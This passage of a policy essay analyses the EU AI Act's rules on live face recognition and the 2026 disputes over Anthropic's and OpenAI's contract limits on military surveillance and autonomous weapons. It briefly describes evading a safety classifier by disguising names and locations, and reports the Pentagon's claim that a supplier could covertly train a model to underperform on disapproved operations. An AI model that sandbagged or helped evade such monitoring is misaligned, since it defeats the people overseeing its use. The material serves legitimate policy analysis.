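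For terrorism, however, the Commission reads "individual" more loosely. If police know that a group plans an attack at a certain time and place but not who will carry it out, they may search for everyone in a database of the group's members. The size of that database matters. With *N* passers-by, *m* faces on the list and a false-match rate of *f* per comparison, the expected number of false matches is about

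*N* × *m* × *f*.

If 50,000 people attend an event and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search for one man would produce a false match at about one in 20 such events. A search for 10,000 people would produce about 500 false matches at each event. The Act doesn't limit the number of faces on the list.

### The conditions and their records

The exceptions apply in a member state only if it has passed a law allowing them. The law must specify which exceptions the police may use and for which crimes.

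The police must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and register it in an EU database. For each use, they need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people concerned. Citing earlier case law, the Commission suggests that a prosecutor involved in the investigation would not be independent enough.

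In an emergency, the police can start before they have approval, but must request it within 24 hours. The Commission counts the 24 hours from the first comparison of faces and expects logs to show when that happened. If the court refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Deletion protects the people scanned, but it could destroy evidence of what the police did unless the log survives.

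| Condition | Record | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Statute, sent to the Commission within 30 days of adoption | Anyone |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Written assessment of the system | Authorities; Article 5 does not require publication |
| Registration | Entry in a non-public part of the EU database | A few authorities |
| Approval of each use | Reasoned request and decision | The court or authority that decides |
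| Notification of each use | Notice without sensitive operational details | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |
| Annual reports | Aggregated figures, including decisions on requests and their results | Anyone, once the Commission publishes its report |

Regulators receive a record of every lawful use, which is more than any of the weapons rules provide. The public gets the statute and the totals. Article 5 does not require the reports to include the number of faces scanned or people wrongly stopped, so approval to scan a street corner for an hour could add as much to the published count as approval to scan a railway station for a week. The count would also omit any use that the police never reported.

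### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The Act therefore does not cover weapons W1 to W4 as long as they are used only for those purposes. Under the same exclusion, an intelligence agency, or a company working for one, can run live face recognition in a station without meeting any of the conditions above.

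The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If police borrow the agency's system for a criminal investigation, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. But the Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as national security, while the Act also lists terrorism among the crimes for which police need approval. Whether a search for a terrorism suspect needs a judge's approval can therefore depend on which service conducts it. *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), by the digital rights group CDT Europe, warned that national security and law enforcement activities could be conflated. A government that wanted to avoid the conditions could have its intelligence service run the search, and the regulators who receive the police's notifications would not be notified.

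### Building face databases

Live identification needs a database of faces. Article 5(1)(e) bans the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to companies as well as police and has no exceptions for serious crime.

The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner. Collecting pictures of one criminal or a defined group of victims is targeted, and therefore allowed. But a company that scraped one group after another until it had everybody would break the ban, because the result would be effectively the same as untargeted scraping. The ban applies if the database can be used for face recognition, even if that isn't its only intended purpose. The Geneva definition of autonomous weapons also depends on what a system can do.

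The ban does not cover voice recordings, or images used only to train a model and not to identify anyone. It also does not cover databases from before February 2025 that have not grown through scraping since, though data protection law does. Dutch and Italian regulators had already used that law to fine Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of images of faces, €30.5 million and €20 million respectively.

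### Practice since February 2025

Hungary became the first prominent test of the EU ban. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly, an offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The Budapest march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and police later said they would not penalise participants.

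Attending a march is not an Annex II crime, and a national law cannot add to the three purposes the Act allows. Live identification of the marchers for that offence would therefore have been illegal if it counted as law enforcement. To avoid the ban, Hungary could search the footage after the march, which Article 5 does not forbid. It could also argue that a petty offence is not a "criminal offence", so identifying the marchers was not law enforcement. The second option is weaker, because the Court of Justice considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the state's own label.

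The rules on penalties and supervision only began to apply on 2 August 2025, after the march. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Responsibility is split among many national authorities. Earlier data protection cases on this kind of identification had all targeted private firms, and the Commission had yet to publish its template for the fundamental-rights assessment, according to another part of the series (Future of Privacy Forum). Police forces may also have less to fear from a fine than companies do. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

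Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to the ban on live identification or its conditions. The EU added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Unlike the ban on live identification, which does not apply to developers, the new bans apply to developers who could have foreseen such material and did not take reasonable precautions.

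The more important change for surveillance is a 16-month delay to the duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com. The rules on searching stored video were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, police who search stored footage must follow data protection and national law but not Article 26(10).

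### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

The European Parliament supported a full ban in June 2023, while national governments wanted exceptions for their police, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, published during the negotiations. In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use of...*, the legal scholar Gikay also argued against a full ban.

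The best case for the exceptions is a search in which police have only minutes to find someone. In one of the Commission's examples, an attacker kills twelve people at a Christmas market. Police use live face recognition at the nearby railway station, and at the stations where departing trains will arrive, to find out where he is going. Officers watching hundreds of screens would probably miss him, and searching the recordings the next day would be too late.

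Critics reply that the law is at best a partial ban. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, says the law bans only "some uses" of live identification by police and urges member states to make the ban complete. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing". Critics also worry about the equipment, because a city that installs cameras to find kidnapped children can use them on everyone else, and a person walking past cannot tell whether the recognition software is on.

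The exceptions are narrower than the critics' harshest descriptions suggest. They do not permit general crime prevention, stadium watchlists or searches for shoplifters, the uses that would subject most people to constant identification. The critics have a stronger case about what the ban never covered, especially stored video and the intelligence services. Whether their worry about equipment is justified depends largely on the judges. The annual figures will show if courts approve nearly every request, but not whether the requests were good or the judges lenient.

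## Anthropic's two red lines and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's two limits on the US military's use of Claude took up only a few words each, while the EU's ban on live face recognition fills several pages with definitions, exceptions and conditions. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in early 2026 after it refused to drop the limits, and the lawsuits that followed made public much of what the two sides had said to each other.

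### The words of the limits

The fullest public statement came from Anthropic's chief executive on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for "mass domestic surveillance" or "fully autonomous weapons". He defined the weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not define mass domestic surveillance, but gave the example of AI assembling purchased records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

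Anthropic has not published the contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the usage policy for the military had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei's version differs because it uses "domestic", which refers to a place, instead of "Americans", which refers to a group of people. "Domestic" protects a German student in Ohio but does not clearly protect an American living in Berlin, while "Americans" protects the American but not clearly the student.

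Neither version covers foreigners abroad. Amodei supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and by January 2026 the military's policy also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The limits don't cover partly autonomous weapons either, and Amodei called the ones used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He did not mention software that proposes targets for a person to approve, but such software still keeps a person in the loop.

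Amodei did not present the weapons limit as permanent. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei did not specify how reliable a model would have to be, so nobody could tell from the statement when the limit should end. Senator Slotkin's bill sets a better test for its waiver by comparing a weapon's unintended results with those of trained human operators.

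His objection to mass surveillance was mainly one of principle, so a more accurate model would not resolve it. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. In an email to the Pentagon, he also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

### Stricter words for everyone else

Other customers have to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. The policy forbids developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids tracking a person's location, movements, communications or associations without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". The word "mass" does not appear in that ban, so a reviewer can find a violation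 even if only one person was tracked.

No intelligence agency could work under a ban on tracking people without their consent, since that is much of its job. The policy therefore lets Anthropic write different restrictions into contracts with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic had made room for ordinary military and intelligence work, so its remaining red lines cover only "mass" surveillance and "fully" autonomous weapons.

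| Use | The two limits of February 2026 | General usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| W3: drone that keeps heading for the vehicle its pilot clicked on | Allowed, because the pilot chose the target | Forbidden |
| W4: software whose targets an officer approves within seconds | Allowed, however briefly the officer looks | Forbidden |
| S1: profiles from purchased phone locations | Forbidden if "mass", but no number defines that | Forbidden for each person tracked without consent |
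| S3: sorting foreign intercepts that contain citizens' calls | Unclear | Forbidden for each person tracked without consent |

W3 becomes harder to classify if the drone looks for a new vehicle after losing the first. The drone then selects and engages a target by itself, but a manufacturer could deny that humans were out of the loop "entirely" because a pilot launched it and picked the original target. More generally, Claude might write a drone's guidance software without running on the drone, and it is debatable whether Claude would then "power" the weapon. The general policy avoids this question by covering development as well as operation.

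S1 is the use Amodei described in his example, but an agency that profiled 5,000 people at a time could still argue that this was not mass surveillance. In S3, ranking the intercepts is foreign intelligence, which he supports, but if the intercepts include millions of Americans' calls, ranking them also looks like mass domestic surveillance. He did not say which description takes priority.

Anthropic would also have struggled to discover a breach. The district court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the military's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security work gives each prompt a risk score, but only the government's side can see the scores. If the contract had provided for an auditor, the auditor could have started with those records.

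### From the contract to the blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept its two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

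The Pentagon's negotiator was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office is one of three that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael emailed Amodei that month that Anthropic's guardrails were "just not workable", The Next Web (2026) reports from the court record. Amodei replied that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans from it.

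On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

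Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on Thursday that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest draft paired an apparent compromise with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei refused the terms that day.

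At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

The formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the department's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenge designations under the second statute directly in the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

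### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case starts with the argument that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it. A company that writes its own rule into a contract imposes that rule without having to persuade voters or Congress. If other suppliers did the same, an officer using a system with parts from five companies would have to follow five sets of company rules as well as the law.

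Undefined limits make this worse because a commander cannot know in advance how the company will interpret them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, stresses that operations become uncertain when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation for tomorrow can't wait for lawyers to agree whether a search of phone records is "mass" surveillance.

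For its third argument, the government told the California court that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. A supplier that disapproved of an operation could, for example, train the next version to perform badly in similar ones. This would be hard to detect, because nobody can tell from a language model's code how it will behave, and testers find only the faults they think to look for. Other contractors also build Claude into their products, so the department cannot remove the risk just by ending its own contract.

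Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic believed it was describing what its product could safely do, and that its engineers know this better than the customer does. On tampering, Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

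The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a contract term that both sides know before they sign, because the Pentagon can buy from somebody else. The argument also assumes that the customer doesn't decide what "lawful" means. The main US restraint on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that the defense secretary can rewrite, so an "any lawful use" clause lets the customer change the limits on its own. The Pentagon could reply that at least the secretary answers to an elected president.

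The complaint about uncertainty is the most convincing of the three, and Anthropic could have done more to address it with definitions. The fear of tampering applies to every supplier of AI models. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. If tampering is a serious danger, the department should test OpenAI's models, which it adopted under a rival contract, just as hard.

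### Two courts and two designations

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

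The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the two limits for two years while the Pentagon gave it a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. The government had also kept seeking Anthropic's help, including with the company's new model, Mythos. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle the government to punish its critics.

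She also found that the designation did not fit § 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. She read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The procedure was also defective, because Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, although the regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record discussed milder measures, and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

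The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued integration as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarise the majority as reasoning that the secretary is responsible for weighing the risks of new technology.

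Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The government made this argument in a September filing, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The decision in Washington keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, while Anthropic's victory in California protects the rest of its business. The judges mainly disagreed about how much evidence the government needs before it may distrust a supplier. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage, and the majority in Washington was more willing to defer to the secretary.

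On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also objected that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

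### Would better wording have helped?

Neither court needed to decide what "mass surveillance" or "fully autonomous" means. The concrete cases the two sides argued about are better evidence of whether vague wording caused the dispute.

In early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical attack on the United States with hypersonic missiles, which Anthropic's models could help to stop. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to a red line. He cited this as proof that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. Lin interpreted the statement only as an offer to allow exceptions.

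Sharper wording would probably have settled this case. An exception that depends on a phone call is badly drafted because it involves the supplier in the operation, even if the supplier always says yes. The contract could have exempted weapons that intercept incoming missiles, as the Pentagon's directive already exempts supervised defences of bases and ships from senior review. Michael rejected that distinction in an email reported by The Next Web, writing that the Pentagon did not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, although the Pentagon's own flow chart does.

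In another case, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a real military operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael himself wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted the use. No clause was in dispute, so a better clause would not have helped much, though a clear list of forbidden uses might have made the question sound less like a threat.

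The disagreement over purchased data was more fundamental. In an internal memo summarised by Coinlive, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon proposed deleting a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", which he considered a core safeguard against mass domestic surveillance. This is only Anthropic's account, but if it is accurate, the Pentagon objected to what the clause covered. Defining "bulk" might have narrowed the dispute. Executive Order 14086, for example, does not count any collection that starts from a list of phone numbers as bulk. With that definition, the clause would have restricted the Pentagon less and protected Americans less. The two sides would still have had to agree on whether the military may use AI to analyse data about Americans that it can lawfully buy.

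Hegseth's January order was an even greater obstacle, because it required "any lawful use" in every contract, so the Pentagon had to refuse even a precise limit. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides which uses are allowed. Vagueness still hurt Anthropic, because it gave the Pentagon a practical objection in addition to the one of principle. Parnell said the department wanted neither of the forbidden uses. It would have given up little by promising to avoid them if they were clearly defined, but a promise with undefined terms might also have ruled out uses it did want.

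Michael himself seems to have thought the two sides could agree on wording. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

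## OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that its rival Anthropic had refused. It reached its deal on 27 February 2026, after a few days of negotiation and hours after Hegseth announced that he was blacklisting Anthropic. The next day it published two paragraphs of the contract on a web page, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. On 2 March, after protests from users and employees, OpenAI announced two more sentences on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

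Most of the contract remains unpublished. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's papers on its deals with four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the government completely blacked out a section of OpenAI's 27 February version called "System Oversight", which an auditor would want to read first. OpenAI has described, but not quoted, the terms that give it control over its safety filters, let it terminate the contract and exclude intelligence agencies.

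### A ban that depends on other rules

Under the published text, OpenAI's models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". The red line on the web page has no such condition, so it is broader than the limit in the contract.

A reviewer applying the clause must first find a rule that requires human control. No US law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no current rule on conventional weapons triggers the clause. OpenAI could answer that the clause must mean the directive, because the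 next sentence cites it. Even on that reading, the clause forbids only what the directive already forbids. The limit on "other high-stakes decisions" likewise covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a person.

The clause does add a consequence, because no outside company can enforce the directive itself. Once the same requirement is in a contract, a breach of policy is also a breach of a promise to OpenAI, which can object and perhaps leave. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, dismissed the words after "all lawful use" as "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with him, according to Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

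### If the Pentagon rewrites its policy

OpenAI says on its page that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, wrote that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that American courts would read the words differently. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing competitors because regulators promised them favourable accounting rules. Their contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes. Congress then abolished the accounting rules, and the Supreme Court held that the banks had to obey the new law, although the government might owe them damages. Companies that want a contract to follow the law as it stood on a certain date normally include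 an explicit "freezing clause", which the published text lacks.

These precedents fit OpenAI's situation imperfectly. They mostly concern governments that passed stricter or less favourable laws after signing, whereas the worry here is that Hegseth will loosen his own directive. The Pentagon could promise to meet an older, stricter standard without limiting what Congress may enact. But the promise has to be in the contract, and the published weapons paragraph gives a date only in the sentence on testing, which cites the directive "dtd 25 January 2023". The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy". If the Pentagon issued a looser directive, OpenAI could plausibly insist on the 2023 testing requirements but would struggle to insist on the 2023 requirements for human judgment. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that it could insist even on the testing requirements, because they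 read the testing sentence as a description of the directive rather than a promise.

The words "as in force on 27 February 2026" would have removed most of the doubt about which version of the directive applies. Senator Slotkin's bill ties its weapons rules to a dated version. The question may soon matter, because President Trump ordered a review of the directive in June.

### Surveillance before and after the amendment

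The February text required any handling of private information for intelligence purposes to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing rules. Its only other limit was that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any restriction would make monitoring "constrained", including a rule that analysts must log in. An agency could also deny that records anyone can buy are "private". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse huge amounts of purchased data could amount to mass surveillance.

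The amendment is considerably better. Under its first sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using commercial personal data. Neither sentence contains the word "mass", so surveillance of a single person could be a breach. The restriction on commercial data also goes beyond current law, as Carson acknowledged.

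Several words in the contract still allow a good deal of surveillance. Suppose a military unit asks a model to find likely foreign agents in a city's phone records, and the model returns the movements of 300 Americans. The unit can say that it did not *intentionally* use the system to watch Americans, because it was looking for foreigners. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests defining surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring special procedures for them. "Deliberate" has the same weakness. The wording also has the gaps of both Anthropic versions, since "U.S. persons or nationals" leaves out most foreigners in the country and "domestic" may leave out Americans abroad.

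The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Those words could simply reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement supports the second reading and leaves interpretation to the Pentagon.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Carson testing the amendment by imagining how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would interpret it. The lawyer would first claim that "surveillance" has its narrow FISA meaning, which excludes analysing purchased records. He would then argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following somebody over time. On that view, an analyst could still ask which people in Tulsa had a certain phone near a certain street on 2 March.

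The first of these arguments is weak because the amendment expressly includes commercial data, and an interpretation that excludes it would leave those words with no purpose. The second is stronger because a single search is not obviously "tracking". But an agency could run 10,000 single searches a day. A ban on *retrieving or inferring* a US person's location from purchased data without an individual legal basis would close this gap.

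OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Mulligan named the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Fortune (2026). This restriction is easier to check than the others, because an auditor only has to look at which organisation holds the account. But it does not cover intelligence staff in other parts of the military. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (Poulson) found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is not formally an intelligence agency, but one officer has led both it and the NSA. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in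 August that the NSA also wants access to "all" AI models as part of a government testing programme. An outsider would have trouble confirming that the agency only tested the models and did not use them on intercepts.

The table applies the contract wording alone to the two weapons and three kinds of surveillance that bear most on OpenAI's models.

| Use | Text of 28 February | With the amendment of 2 March |
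|---|---|---|
| W3: drone that keeps heading for the vehicle its pilot clicked on | Allowed, because the pilot chose the target | No change |
| W4: software whose targets an officer approves within seconds | Allowed, however briefly the officer looks | No change |
| S1: profiles from purchased phone locations | Probably allowed, since the purchase is lawful and "unconstrained" excludes little | Forbidden for deliberate tracking of US persons; single searches disputed |
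| S2: face search over stored video | Probably allowed for intelligence; police work must fit the laws on military involvement | Following a known American through the footage is forbidden; searching for an unknown suspect is unclear |
| S3: sorting foreign intercepts that contain citizens' calls | Allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | The NSA needs a new agreement; other units can call the citizens' calls unintentional |

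### What the deployment could detect

Besides this wording, OpenAI relies on the way it supplies the models, which it argues will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its four safeguards would catch different kinds of misuse.

The first is cloud-only access. The models run in data centres, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. This addresses W3 better than the contract clause does, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. Every request can also be recorded in one place. But OpenAI goes too far when it claims that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, points out that a model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, as a human drone pilot does. Jamming would often prevent this in Ukraine,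 but not everywhere. A model in the cloud could also pick targets and pass them to simpler drones. The server's records would then show the list of targets but not whether an officer had looked at it.

The second safeguard is what OpenAI calls its safety stack. It includes the model's trained refusals, as well as classifiers, which are programs that check requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. A classifier could probably catch an analyst who asks for the home addresses of everyone at a protest in Chicago. It would be much less likely to catch the request if the analyst replaced the names with numbers and described the city as foreign. In an internal memo quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei wrote that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is in the loop, whether its data concerns Americans, or how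 somebody obtained that data. He estimated that such filters were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Amodei was attacking a competitor and later apologised for the memo (Fortune, 2026), but his technical point is sound.

Filters also produce false alarms. If a fraction *p* of requests breaks the rules, and the filter flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of flagged requests that are real breaches is

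*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a breach, and that the filter flags 90% of breaches and 1% of harmless requests. Among ten million requests, it would flag 90 breaches and about 100,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged requests would be a breach. Ten million is a realistic number, since Warren quotes the Pentagon boasting of "tens of millions of prompts" from its staff in five months. Reviewing the flagged requests at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. OpenAI could reduce the work by looking for patterns, such as an account that submits 50,000 names in one night, but only if it can keep and search the records.

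The third safeguard is staff with security clearances, who would have to do that reviewing. OpenAI promises to have engineers work alongside the military and to keep safety researchers "in the loop". The February contract lets the engineers work in combatant commands, according to The Intercept. An engineer who helps a unit set up the system may notice the unit using it to build profiles of Americans, even if each request looks innocent. But the engineers' main task is to make the system useful, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling colleagues without clearance what they see. They also cannot watch every unit. A national security lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

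The last safeguard is termination. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach and then defend its reading of a word such as "intentionally". Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. If the deal is instead an "other transaction", a flexible agreement often used for prototypes, the company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI's announcement did not identify which kind of agreement it signed. A threat to leave may also be ineffective in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

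### More than a usage policy?

OpenAI's best argument is that a usage policy depends on the customer's honesty, whereas a company that runs its own filters can stop a forbidden request before anybody acts on the answer. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Critics called the comparison unfair to Anthropic, and thezvi reported that Claude's national security version also had refusals, classifiers and engineers on site.

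The later court record supports OpenAI's side of this comparison more than its critics expected. If OpenAI can read the records and update its classifiers on the classified network, it has a means of enforcement that Anthropic lacked, since Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. Anthropic's limits were broader, but OpenAI would have a better chance of noticing a breach of its narrower ones. So far, the only evidence for that advantage is OpenAI's own description.

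The strongest legal criticism is that the department could treat a filter's refusal of a lawful request as a failure to deliver, because the contract allows all lawful purposes. According to thezvi, negotiators in the Anthropic talks believed that under such a clause a company could not design its filters to refuse lawful requests unless the contract specifically forbade the use. If they were right, a limit that only repeats existing law gives OpenAI no basis for blocking lawful requests. The amendment on purchased data would do more, because it gives OpenAI a basis for blocking some searches that the law permits. The published text contains no comparable provision on weapons.

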